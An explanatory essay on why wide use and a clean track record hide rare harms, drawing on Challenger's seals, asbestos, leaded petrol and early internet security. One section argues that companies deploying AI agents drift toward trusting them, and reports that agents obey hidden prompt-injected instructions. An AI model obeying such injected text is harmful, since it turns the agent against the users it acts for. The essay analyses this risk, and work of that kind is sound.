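Most users see only their own part of the record, and that part usually contains no rare harms. Suppose an agent does serious damage in one of every 10,000 sessions. A developer who has run 1,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of having seen no damage. If a million developers have each run 1,000 sessions, there have been about 100,000 damaging sessions, but about nine in ten of the developers have never had one.

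In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and three colleagues published an experiment on how such experience affects choices. Some students read a description of two options, for example a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Others saw no description but could click two buttons on a screen as often as they liked to sample each option's outcomes before making one choice that counted. For that pair, 36% of the students who read the description took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking.

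The students who clicked typically tried each button only about seven times. Seven tries miss a 10% event nearly half the time, so many students never saw the large loss. They judged the risk by what they had seen, and gave more weight to the most recent results. But seven tries without a large loss are compatible with a risk as high as 35%.

People also misread the warnings they do get. In 2008 Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published studies of near misses, in which a project escapes disaster by luck. They asked people to judge the manager of an imaginary space mission that had succeeded, failed or been a near miss. The manager made the same decisions in each version. People rated the manager of the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

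In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley had people steer an imaginary Mars rover that might break down if it drove through a storm. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive on, even though everyone was told the same probability of a breakdown. The researchers concluded that near misses make a given risk feel smaller.

A near miss can be good news if a safeguard stopped the accident as its designers intended. When a rope catches a falling climber, she has some evidence that the rope works. If a ledge happened to stop her instead, the fall shows only that she is liable to slip and gives her no more reason to trust the rope.

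### The shuttle's seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a whole organization can make this mistake. She coined the term "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. *Normalization of Deviance* (Wright, 2025) recounts that NASA officials had repeatedly approved shuttle flights despite a known problem with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets' joints.

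The seals were meant to keep hot gas from escaping, and the design did not allow for any damage to them. Engineers found the first eroded seal after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The shuttle had come back safely, so they analysed the erosion, judged it tolerable and carried on. When worse erosion appeared on later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted. In Vaughan's account, hardly anyone thought they were breaking a rule. They followed NASA's formal procedures for accepting risks, and the amount of erosion they considered acceptable rose a little each time.

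Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected to treating the earlier flights as evidence of safety. The seals were not supposed to erode, so the erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint. He compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Officials had claimed a safety factor of three because a seal had eroded only a third of the way to failure. Feynman answered that a bridge has no safety factor if one of its beams cracks a third of the way through under a load it was meant to carry.

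The shuttle's count of successful flights was weak evidence of its safety. Challenger was lost on the program's 25th flight, and 24 flights without a loss show only that the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight was probably below about 12%. Some NASA managers put that chance at 1 in 100,000, which would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss to demonstrate. Working engineers told Feynman it was closer to 1 in 100. By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights.

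The record did contain a useful warning about cold. The air at Challenger's launch was 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than at any earlier launch, and some engineers had argued the night before that cold would stiffen the seals. The discussion focused on flights with damaged seals, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. Including the undamaged flights would have made it obvious that damage was more common in the cold. Seals had been damaged on all four flights with joints colder than 65 degrees, but on only 3 of the 20 warmer ones.

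### Are AI agents following the same path?

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who finds ways to attack AI systems, argued in December 2025 that companies are repeating NASA's mistake. Willison (2025) quotes his essay at length and endorses it in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger notes that AI models do not reliably follow instructions, particularly when an attacker can influence what they read, yet companies let the models' output set off actions with real consequences. Because these actions usually go well, companies relax, and some stop having people check at all. They come to "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

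Prompt injection fits this argument well. Willison worried that nobody would care about the danger until an attack did enough economic harm to make headlines. The habit of tolerating danger may be older than agents. In *Normalization of deviance*, Luu (2015) argued that software companies routinely learn to live with dangerous practices, but he relied on anecdotes, many from his own career, which cannot show how common the problem is.

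A defender of the companies could reply that dropping a precaution is often sensible. At first, developers had little idea what an agent would do and had not measured the danger, so they approved its every command. After millions of commands, they know much more. Approval also becomes less useful as people get into the habit of clicking "yes", so a company may be safer if it drops approval and restricts which files the agent can reach. And an agent that does what its user asked is working as designed, unlike the shuttle's joint, whose seals burned on some flights that landed safely.

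A record of use without disaster is good evidence about accidents. If an agent has run a particular kind of command a million times and hardly ever done damage, a developer can reasonably stop approving each use of that command. The record is poor evidence about prompt injection, because agents rarely encounter it in ordinary sessions. Rehberger and other researchers have repeatedly shown agents obeying hidden instructions in demonstrations that hurt nobody. A company that dismisses these demonstrations because no customer has lost money is reasoning much as NASA did when it kept launching shuttles after seals had burned on earlier flights without causing a disaster.

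To tell which companies have learned and which have drifted, an outsider can ask what a company did before it relaxed a rule. If its security staff spent weeks trying to hijack the agent and failed, their attempts gave real evidence about how it handles attacks, while several months without an incident would have given hardly any.

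## Why did wide use of asbestos and leaded petrol not reveal their dangers sooner?

The damage from asbestos and leaded petrol took years to appear and mostly affected people other than the builders who installed the asbestos and the refiners who added the lead. NASA's engineers could at least inspect the seals after each shuttle flight, but these builders and refiners had nothing similar to inspect. Both products stayed in wide use for decades after specialists warned about them. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) and a 2001 volume with the same title cover asbestos and leaded petrol along with other hazards. Most of these hazards turned out to be real, so the volumes can show how wide use misled people but not how often it does.

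### What the users of asbestos could see

Companies began mining white asbestos at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it. Engineers liked asbestos because it does not burn and conducts little heat. During the First World War, shipbuilders used large amounts of it to protect warships from fire, without considering the danger to shipyard workers, according to OSHwiki, an encyclopedia run by the EU's workplace safety agency. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the 2001 volume, cites a 1919 claim that asbestos could have prevented 95% of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires in the 1870s and 1880s.

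An engineer could hold a flame to an asbestos sheet and see within minutes that it worked, but the diseases it caused in the people who wove or cut it took years to appear. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, usually followed ten or more years of breathing the dust. Lung cancer took 20 to 25 years to appear, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, took about 40 years on average.

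Workers were closer to the illness, but the colleagues they saw every day were survivors. Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, pointed out in 1898 that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who "appear to thrive on their unhealthy calling". In 1952 the company doctor at Turner Brothers, a large British asbestos manufacturer, visited the Canadian mines and was reassured to hear that many men over 70 still worked there. When Gee toured British plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers told him about the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party. Anyone fit enough to attend would look healthy however many others had died, so judging safety from the guests required comparing their number with the number who had started work.

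### Inspectors, doctors and insurers

Deane's 1898 report named asbestos work as one of four dusty trades that were demonstrably dangerous. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, glass-like particles. Other women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910. Policy-makers received these reports and ignored them.

In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who had spent 14 years in an asbestos factory. The man said that of the ten people working in his room when he joined it, he was the only one still alive. Murray had only the patient's word for this, and he added that factories now did more to control dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease, and nobody checked whether the other nine were dead. The same year, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among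 women in asbestos textile work.

By 1918 American and Canadian life insurers generally refused to cover asbestos workers, apparently because of what they knew about dust in general. In a report for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics that year, Frederick Hoffman, the statistician of the insurance company Prudential, wrote that insurers declined these workers because of the "assumed" harm of their working conditions. Prudential's own records contained just 13 deaths of asbestos workers. Three (23%) were from tuberculosis, compared with 27% of deaths across all the trades with mineral dust. Hoffman considered the numbers too small for definite conclusions. Gee and Greenberg go further than Hoffman, writing that insurers had seen enough proof of disease to refuse cover. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* similarly attributes the refusals to the high costs of the workers' risk of disease.

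Their refusal was still useful evidence. An insurer loses money if a worker dies young and gains nothing from fireproof curtains, so it has reason to care about the harm that the users of asbestos overlooked. But turning away such a small trade cost insurers little, and they probably turned away some harmless ones too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that insurers refuse 90% of deadly trades and 30% of harmless but dusty ones. A refusal would then lower the probability that a trade is safe from 50% to 25%, which would be enough to justify an investigation but not to conclude that the trade is deadly.

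The British government investigated ten years later. In 1924 a doctor in Rochdale, where Turner Brothers had a factory, attributed the death of a worker named Nellie Kershaw to asbestos and said he saw 10 to 12 such cases a year. After more case reports, the government asked the medical inspector Edward Merewether and the factory inspector C. W. Price to study the industry. They reported in 1930 that 25% of the 363 workers they examined had asbestosis. The disease affected 66% of those employed for 20 years or more and nobody employed for less than four. The true rates were probably higher, because the study covered only current workers and missed those who had become too ill to continue.

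In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust, together with medical checks and compensation. The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out the builders and insulation workers who used the products. Inspectors brought two prosecutions under the rules in the next 37 years.

### The cancers

Cancer was much harder to recognize. In 1935 two American doctors reported lung cancer in the autopsy of a man with asbestosis. The epidemiologist Richard Doll recalled in *Pott and the prospects for prevention* that this single case had attracted little attention. Germany began compensating asbestosis patients for lung cancer in 1943, but experts elsewhere remained divided. Cureton (1948), in *Squamous Cell Carcinoma Occurring in Asbestosis of the Lung*, blamed the disagreement on the small number of asbestos workers and the shortage of published autopsies.

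Kennaway and Kennaway's *A Further Study of the Incidence of Cancer of the Lung* reports 75 fatal cases of asbestosis in England and Wales between 1939 and 1944, compared with 2,699 of silicosis, a similar disease caused by stone dust. The asbestos workers who died had been employed for an average of 15 years, compared with 34 for the silicosis victims, but anyone who compared only the totals might have thought asbestos a minor problem.

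In 1949 Merewether compared autopsies of people with asbestosis and people with silicosis. He found lung cancer in 31 of the 235 people with asbestosis (13.2%), but in only 1.3% of those with silicosis. Both groups had lungs scarred by inhaled dust, so dust in general could not easily explain the difference.

Asbestos had been in commercial use for three-quarters of a century before Doll's study settled whether it caused lung cancer. Turner Brothers' own doctor had looked for lung cancer around Rochdale three times without finding an excess, though he admitted that he knew nothing about statistics. In 1953 the company asked Doll to look. He followed 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years where they were likely to breathe asbestos. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* recounts that 11 of them died of lung cancer, when national death rates would have predicted 0.8. Chance alone would produce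 an excess that large about once in a billion times. Turner's directors tried to stop Doll from publishing his results, but he did so in 1955.

Mesothelioma came to light because a South African doctor, C. A. Sleggs, noticed that some patients with fluid around their lungs did not respond to tuberculosis drugs, and that these patients all came to his hospital in Kimberley from the same direction. *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province* (Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand, 1960) described 33 cases of the cancer. The patients included housewives, cattle herders and an insurance agent, so the link with asbestos emerged only when the researchers investigated where each had lived and worked. One accountant had left an asbestos mining district at age seven, and his only later contact with asbestos was auditing a mine's accounts. All but one of the 33 had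 probably breathed asbestos. Pathologists in Johannesburg had examined 10,000 other lungs over five years without finding the disease.

Workers who installed asbestos were in more danger than those who made it, but most researchers had studied factories. When a manufacturer refused to let the American physician Irving Selikoff see its records, he used a trade union's instead. In *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia* (1964), Selikoff, Churg and Hammond traced 632 insulation workers who had joined the trade before 1943. By the end of 1962, cancer of the lung or its lining had killed 45 of them, compared with an expected 6.6, although their exposure had been fairly light and intermittent.

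At a New York conference in October 1964 where Selikoff presented his findings, another study suggested that the better-ventilated parts of the Rochdale factory might no longer be dangerous, but too few men had worked under the improved conditions for long enough to tell. Manufacturers could argue indefinitely that the danger had passed, because each new case of disease came from dust that a worker had breathed decades earlier, when the factory was dirtier. Murray had reassured the 1906 inquiry in much the same way.

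### How the use of asbestos ended

Asbestos imports into what is now the European Union peaked in the mid-1970s, about ten years after Selikoff's study, and stayed above 800,000 tonnes a year until 1980. In 1967 *The Lancet* called asbestos "often irreplaceable", although some American oil refineries had been using mineral wool for insulation since the 1940s. Asbestos was cheap partly because its makers paid little of the cost of the diseases it caused. They also formed cartels that held back substitutes.

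Publicity and lawsuits changed behaviour more than further research did. In 1982 a British television documentary followed Alice Jefferson, who was dying of mesothelioma at 47 after working for a few months at an asbestos plant in Yorkshire. The government soon tightened its limits on asbestos dust. Also in 1982, Johns Manville, the world's largest asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy to deal with victims' claims, although it was still profitable. Britain's ban on all asbestos took effect in 1999, and EU countries had until 2005 to follow.

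In the United States, a federal appeals court threw out a ban on asbestos in 1991. The Environmental Protection Agency issued another in 2024, covering the remaining uses of white asbestos. On 19 November 2026 the same court dismissed every challenge to the new ban because none of the challengers had shown a right to sue (Gelman, 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*). The court did not consider whether the ban was justified. Asbestos left over from past uses remains unregulated.

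Around 2000, researchers expected asbestos to cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the next 35 years. The World Health Organization now attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide to asbestos exposure at work. One London surgeon died of mesothelioma at 47 despite his medical knowledge. As a student and trainee, he had walked through hospital tunnels with damaged pipe insulation.

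### Leaded petrol and its drivers

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to sell more powerful engines, but these suffered from "knock", which happens when fuel ignites too early. Thomas Midgley, its chief chemist, found that the compound tetraethyl lead prevented it. General Motors, Standard Oil and the chemical company DuPont set up the Ethyl Corporation to make the additive, and kept the word "lead" out of its name and sales literature.

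Leaded petrol made a driver's engine run better, but the exhaust spread lead over everyone nearby. Suppose that in a hypothetical city of 250,000 households with one car each, leaded petrol saves each household $20 a year, and each car's lead does $100 of harm a year, spread evenly over the city. Each household suffers $100 of harm from all the cars together, so it is $80 worse off than if nobody used the fuel. But a household that gives it up loses $20 and avoids only 0.04 cents of harm from its own car. A driver could therefore be certain that the lead was poisoning children and still be better off financially by buying the fuel.

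According to Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, the 2013 volume's chapter on leaded petrol, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service as early as 1922 that lead dust would probably collect near the ground on busy streets. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked General Motors whether it had considered the danger. Midgley replied that the average street would probably contain too little lead to detect, though "no actual experimental data has been taken".

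In October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died within days and another 35 had severe symptoms. At least six more workers died at DuPont and General Motors sites. New York State banned leaded petrol. The US Bureau of Mines then released results from animal experiments that seemed to show no risk to the public, but General Motors had paid for the experiments and the Ethyl Corporation had the right to approve the drafts. The dean of Harvard Medical School and other critics objected that the researchers had used too few animals and exposed them for too short a time.

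### The conference of 1925

In May 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol in Washington, which lasted less than seven hours. Industry representatives argued that the poisoned factory workers had been careless and that conditions on the street were nothing like those in a factory. An Ethyl executive called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

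Emery Hayhurst, of Ohio's health department, argued that 27 months of public use should have been long enough for poisonings to appear, and since none had, he was prepared to call leaded petrol safe. But slow poisoning would also have produced no visible cases in that time. A week earlier, Hayhurst had written privately that he largely agreed with a government scientist who wanted to keep lead away from the public, but feared that restrictions would hold back progress. He was also a paid consultant to Ethyl. His public support is therefore better evidence of what he thought the country needed than of whether he believed lead was safe.

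Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists examined 252 drivers, garage staff and factory workers over seven months. The committee found "no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", provided that the government regulated it. It also warned that conditions might change if the fuel became widespread, and that longer exposure might cause chronic disease in susceptible people. It urged the Public Health Service to continue the research, but the service never did. The service recommended a limit on the additive rather than regulating it, and Ethyl readily accepted the limit.

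### What the refiners' choice was worth

By the mid-1930s at least 70% of American petrol contained lead, and only one major brand did without it. But each refiner's use of lead was not necessarily a separate expert judgement. Ethyl refused to let dealers wholesale its additive if they cut prices or used alcohol in other fuels, and it defended this practice until it lost in the Supreme Court in 1940. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticizing leaded petrol, which it declared entirely safe for motorists and the public.

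Approval abroad added little independent evidence that leaded petrol was safe, because the British approval relied partly on the same people as the American one. A British committee concluded in 1930 that the fuel posed no risk even to police officers directing traffic. Its advisers included the US Surgeon General, who by then was promoting the fuel, and Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who had spoken for the industry at the 1925 conference. The additive then spread through Britain and the rest of Europe.

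### Kehoe's standard of proof

Kehoe ran a research laboratory founded with money from Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors. For about 40 years, almost all research on the lead additive came from these and other companies in the industry. In an early study, Kehoe compared workers who handled the additive with men in other jobs at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was naturally present in people and could not be doing much harm. When critics objected that both groups had breathed the fumes, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too.

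Kehoe had no comparison group free of lead exposure from human activity, so he could not determine whether that exposure was harmful. As leaded petrol spread, people without such exposure became even harder to find.

At the 1925 conference, public health experts wanted the industry to show that leaded petrol was safe before selling it. Kehoe argued that the fuel should stay on sale until somebody proved that it harmed the public. His standard has some merit. Nobody can prove that a product is completely harmless, and Hayhurst noted in his letter that the case against lead would apply equally to a thousand other poisons in modern life.

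But a lack of proof is informative only if somebody is looking for it in a way that would succeed. Suppose that research would never "prove" harm from a safe product, and would prove harm from a dangerous one with probability *c*. Then:

likelihood ratio of no proof = 1 ÷ (1 − *c*)

If independent researchers have a 90% chance of finding any harm, their failure to find it is 10 times as likely if the product is safe as if it is harmful. If the only researchers work for the manufacturer and use poor comparison groups, their chance of finding harm might be 5%, and the ratio is about 1.05. In 1966 Kehoe told a Senate committee that there was no evidence of danger to public health. Because there had been so little independent research, his statement should have reassured the senators very little.

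The geochemist Clair Patterson, who had worked out the age of the Earth from lead in rocks, made the first serious challenge. Lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his samples, so he developed unusually clean methods and used them to measure lead in Greenland ice, ancient mummies and deep-sea fish. In 1965 he argued that the lead in modern people's bodies was common but not natural. Needleman and Gee say the level he and his colleagues found was about 600 times that of pre-industrial people. Kehoe's Mexican farmers had been carrying industrial lead too. Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper before publication, called it naive and recommended printing it so that others could demolish it.

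### How the lead came out

General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, announced in 1970 that it would fit its cars with catalytic converters to meet new pollution limits. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so the cars needed unleaded fuel. The EPA issued separate rules in 1973 to protect health. Ethyl and DuPont sued and lost on appeal in 1976.

Stronger evidence about children followed in 1979. Herbert Needleman and his colleagues collected milk teeth, which preserve a record of past lead exposure, from more than 2,000 children. Children with more lead in their teeth scored roughly 5 points lower on intelligence tests. Other researchers questioned whether lead was responsible, since children who take in more lead often have other disadvantages. In 1988 an advisory group to Britain's Medical Research Council still thought it could not conclude that ordinary urban exposure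 was definitely harmful. By then Britain had already decided to move to unleaded petrol.

Removing lead from petrol provided the comparison that Kehoe's studies had lacked. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. The United States completed its phase-out in 1995, and by 2000 children's average blood lead was 2 micrograms per decilitre, down from 13.7 in 1976. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

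Needleman and Gee cite an estimate that the fall in blood lead raised the average American IQ by 5 or 6 points. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben calculated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total, an average of 2.6 each. Both figures rely on statistical links between blood lead and test scores, and some of the lead came from paint and food cans. Even so, they suggest that the total harm was very large and that no parent or doctor could have seen it in an individual child.

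### What nobody knew, and what people ignored

Asbestos use in Europe and leaded petrol use in the United States and Europe peaked in the mid-1970s, when experts knew much more about some of the harms than about others.

| Harm | Early warning | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | 1898, factory inspector's report | 1930, study of 363 workers |
| Lung cancer from asbestos | 1935, a single autopsy | 1955, deaths among 113 long-serving workers |
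| Mesothelioma | 1960, 33 patients | 1964, deaths of insulation workers |
| Slow poisoning by lead from petrol | 1922 to 1925, predictions by public health experts | 1979, lead in children's teeth |

A shipbuilder in 1915 could not have known about mesothelioma, so his use of asbestos was not evidence of whether it caused the disease. An outsider who understood this would not have taken his use of asbestos as a sign that it was safe in that respect.

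After 1930, wide use of asbestos could mislead people about its safety. A builder in 1950 who had not read Merewether and Price's study might have given an expert's use of asbestos the likelihood ratio of 4.5 from the earlier example, which would have raised his confidence that it was safe from 50% to 82%. But many people who knew that the dust scarred lungs went on making and selling asbestos products, so the true likelihood ratio was close to 1 and his confidence should have stayed near 50%. Turner's attempt to suppress Doll's results, like Ethyl's control over the Bureau of Mines' drafts, made this error more likely because outsiders could see that the products were popular but not what the companies were trying to hide.

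Popularity may even have been slight evidence of danger. A manufacturer who leaves workers and neighbours to bear the cost of disease can undercut a competitor whose product harms nobody. If two products do the same job and one is much cheaper, a buyer should find out whether its price leaves out costs that other people bear.

### Is this only hindsight?

Historians of a disaster can pick out the warnings that came true. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* to the 2001 volume accept that people sometimes could not have foreseen the consequences of inaction. Experts could honestly disagree in 1948 about whether asbestos caused lung cancer, and insurers in 1918 had much less proof than later writers have credited them with. Needleman is not a neutral historian of leaded petrol, since the industry attacked him personally over his research.

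It is also hard to judge how good the alternatives to lead were. Midgley himself praised alcohol as a fuel in 1921, but he thought making it from farm waste would cost $2 a gallon. Some countries routinely used alcohol blends, and American tests in 1933 found a 20% blend almost as good as leaded petrol. Another possible additive, benzene, later turned out to cause cancer.

Some of the delay can be criticised without hindsight, because people had evidence of the danger and did not act on it. British authorities knew in 1930 that asbestos dust caused disease in most long-serving workers, but they barely enforced their rules. Companies kept importing huge quantities of asbestos after the cancer studies of 1955 to 1964. A study for Greenpeace estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. The committee that let sales of leaded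 petrol resume had described how its conclusion might be wrong and had asked for the studies that would reveal any error.

### Which signals were worth more than adoption

Illness among workers was the earliest useful signal, because they received the largest doses. This signal was more informative for asbestos than for lead, since insulation workers and factory workers breathed the same kind of dust. The deaths at the lead plants were weaker evidence about the public, because the men had handled a concentrated chemical while people on the street breathed exhaust. The industry pointed out this real difference but wrongly treated it as proof that the exhaust was safe.

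The strongest evidence came from people who measured the harm independently of the manufacturers. Merewether and Price worked for the government, Selikoff used union records, and Needleman had public money for research that American authorities had largely neglected since 1925. Doll's study shows that a company can commission good research, but that the researcher must be free to publish it. Representatives of Ethyl offered Patterson funding, which he saw as an attempt to buy favourable results. He refused it and soon lost two research contracts, but he did not need Ethyl's permission to measure lead in Greenland's ice.

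## Why did the internet's expert users rely on insecure practices?

Unlike most drivers who bought leaded petrol, many early users of the internet understood the technology, because they had helped to build it. Even so, they routinely sent passwords across it unencrypted well into the 1990s. The harm depended on somebody choosing to attack, rather than building up unseen as it did with asbestos dust, and for years few people attacked.

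### What the users did

People used a program called Telnet to log in to remote computers and another called FTP to transfer files. Both sent passwords as readable text. On a typical office network of the 1980s, every machine on a shared cable received all the traffic, so anyone who controlled one machine could collect the passwords sent over that cable.

Users of Berkeley Unix, an operating system popular in universities, could list the machines they trusted in a file called .rhosts, and their computer then accepted logins from those machines without a password. It recognized a trusted machine by its network address, which a sender can fake. An intruder who got into one account could also get into every machine that trusted it, so part of the risk fell on other people.

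Email had the same weakness. The sender's computer stated who a message was from, and the receiving computer had no way to check.

Experts knew about such problems early. In December 1973 Bob Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, warned users of the internet's predecessor, the ARPANET, that many of them used passwords that were easy to guess. He reported that two high school students in Los Angeles had obtained the password that controlled one of the network's computers.

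### Why security ranked low

The internet's protocols are the rules by which its computers exchange data. David Clark, who had helped lead their development, ranked the seven goals behind them by importance in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988). The first three were to keep the network working when parts of it failed, to carry several kinds of traffic and to connect many kinds of network. Making it easy to attach a computer came sixth, and keeping account of who used what came last.

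The list does not include security. The designers expected a hostile environment, since the military was paying, but they planned for equipment that stopped working. In comments he added in 2013, Clark noted that the paper contains no hint that someone might cause failures on purpose. He found the omission odd and could no longer reconstruct what he and his colleagues had been thinking. When he drew up goals for a new internet around 2008, he put security first.

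Expert users probably relied on insecure practices largely because the network was small. In 1981 it had about 200 computers, mostly at universities, military sites and their contractors, and a user who misbehaved would probably have had to answer to a supervisor. For such a group, the convenience of unencrypted passwords was worth the risk. The experts' behaviour was decent evidence that the practices suited a small network of colleagues, but outsiders could easily take it as evidence about networks in general.

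Their experience may also have seemed good partly because they didn't notice break-ins. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer helping to run the computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, investigated a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts for computer time. He traced it to an intruder in West Germany who was selling what he found to the KGB. The intruder tried to break into about 450 computers and got into more than 30, and few of their managers noticed.

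### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It attacked two popular kinds of machine running Berkeley Unix. It used a debugging feature in the standard mail program that let strangers send commands to the program. It also sent a request to another program, which reported who was logged in, that was too long for the memory set aside and made that program run the worm's code. The worm also guessed passwords and used .rhosts files to reach machines that accepted logins without a password from the one it was on.

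The worm made machines too slow to use, though it did not destroy files. Morris had programmed it to check whether a copy was already running, but one time in seven it kept running even if it found one, so the copies piled up.

News reports said the worm had infected 6,000 computers, a figure people still repeat although nobody counted. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, says he was there when someone came up with the number by guessing that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected a tenth of them.

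Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the worm and sent out fixes within about a day, though many sites had disconnected from the network and received them late. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency set up CERT, a team at Carnegie Mellon University, to coordinate the response to future attacks. Administrators fixed the flaws in the two programs. Most of them kept using .rhosts files and unencrypted passwords, even though the worm had shown how far an intruder could get by exploiting trust between machines.

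### Ten years between a warning and an attack

Five months later, Steven Bellovin of AT&T Bell Laboratories published *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite* (1989), which described flaws that careful programming could not remove because they were in the protocols themselves. He explained several attacks, including one that defeats trust based on addresses.

When one computer contacts another, the second replies with a number that the first must repeat. An attacker who fakes the address of a trusted machine never sees this reply, because it goes to the real machine. But many computers generated these numbers in a predictable pattern. An attacker could make an ordinary connection to learn the current number, work out the next one, and then send a command while posing as the trusted machine.

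Morris had described this trick in 1985, three years before his worm. The first widely reported attack to use it came on Christmas Day 1994, against the computers of the security researcher Tsutomu Shimomura. When the news broke a month later, Metzger's post to a security mailing list, *I would suggest* (1995), referred readers to Bellovin's "classic paper". The instructions had been public for nearly ten years, and users had seen little sign of trouble. They would have been about as likely to see so little trouble whether or not the flaw existed (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so their experience was almost no evidence that it was absent.

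Some of Bellovin's warnings took even longer to come true, and in *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"* (2004), he wrote that some of the dangers had yet to happen. Someone deciding how urgently to act in 1989 could not have told from his paper of that year which attacks would come first.

### How long replacement took

In February 1994 CERT warned that intruders had collected login details for tens of thousands of systems by reading network traffic. After a similar attack on his university in Helsinki, Tatu Ylönen wrote SSH to replace Telnet and the .rhosts programs. SSH encrypts the whole session and identifies machines by cryptographic keys instead of addresses. He released it for free in July 1995, and it had an estimated 20,000 users by the end of the year.

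Professional administrators largely switched over the following decade, but the old programs stayed in use much longer. In 2016 a worm called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, home routers and other devices, mainly by trying factory-set passwords over Telnet. Chrome and Firefox dropped FTP only in 2021. Google and Yahoo waited until 2024 to require bulk email senders to prove which domain, such as example.com, their messages came from.

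A safer protocol helps only when the computers at both ends use it, so the first people to switch gained little. Until 2000, American export rules also restricted strong encryption. Even a safer protocol may solve less than people hope. Bellovin (2004) pointed out in *TCP/IP Security Retrospective* that authenticating email does little to stop a thief who registers paypa1.com, with the digit 1 in place of the last letter, and sends properly authenticated messages from it.

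Not everyone who kept using Telnet after SSH was released in 1995 considered Telnet safe. Some had to wait until the computers they connected to supported SSH.

### Do many expert eyes find the flaws?

In 1997 the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He was describing open-source software, whose code anybody can read. If he was right, heavy use by programmers should be good evidence that such software is secure.

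The arithmetic behind the claim is sound. If each reader independently has a 10% chance of spotting a flaw, two readers will both miss it 81% of the time, but fifty will all miss it only about 0.5% of the time. But the calculation applies only to people who read that part of the code looking for flaws, and a program with millions of users can have hardly any such readers.

OpenSSL is a free library that many websites use to encrypt their connections. At the end of 2011, a volunteer contributed a feature that lets one computer check that another is still there by sending it a short message to repeat. The sender also states the message's length, but the code did not check that this length was correct. Anyone could send a one-character message, claim it was 64,000 characters long, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. One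 colleague reviewed the code and missed the mistake.

OpenSSL released the feature containing the Heartbleed flaw in March 2012. Two teams, one at Google and one at the Finnish company Codenomicon, independently found the flaw, and it became public in April 2014. It affected about half a million websites with trusted security certificates. At the time, OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Its users included some of the richest technology companies in the world, and each could assume that another had checked the code.

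Codenomicon and Google eventually found the flaw, which is some support for Raymond. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues searched stored network traffic and found no sign of attacks before the announcement, but they saw the first within 22 hours after it. The two years without known attacks had depended on attackers not knowing about the flaw.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell. The more serious one appears when a request reaches its memory limit at a particular moment. PHP can then leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid, which lets a stranger run commands on the server. On one common set-up, the attacker needs no password and the website's own code cannot block the attack.

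*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with help from an OpenAI model, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Researchers at Wiz, a Google-owned security company, found the flaws separately using models from both companies. OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. Calif said its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model. OpenAI sells models and Calif sells expertise, so each had a reason to prefer its own explanation.

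Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an earlier flaw involving PHP's memory limit, which the researcher Stefan Esser found in 2004. He considered his method of attack too dangerous to publish.

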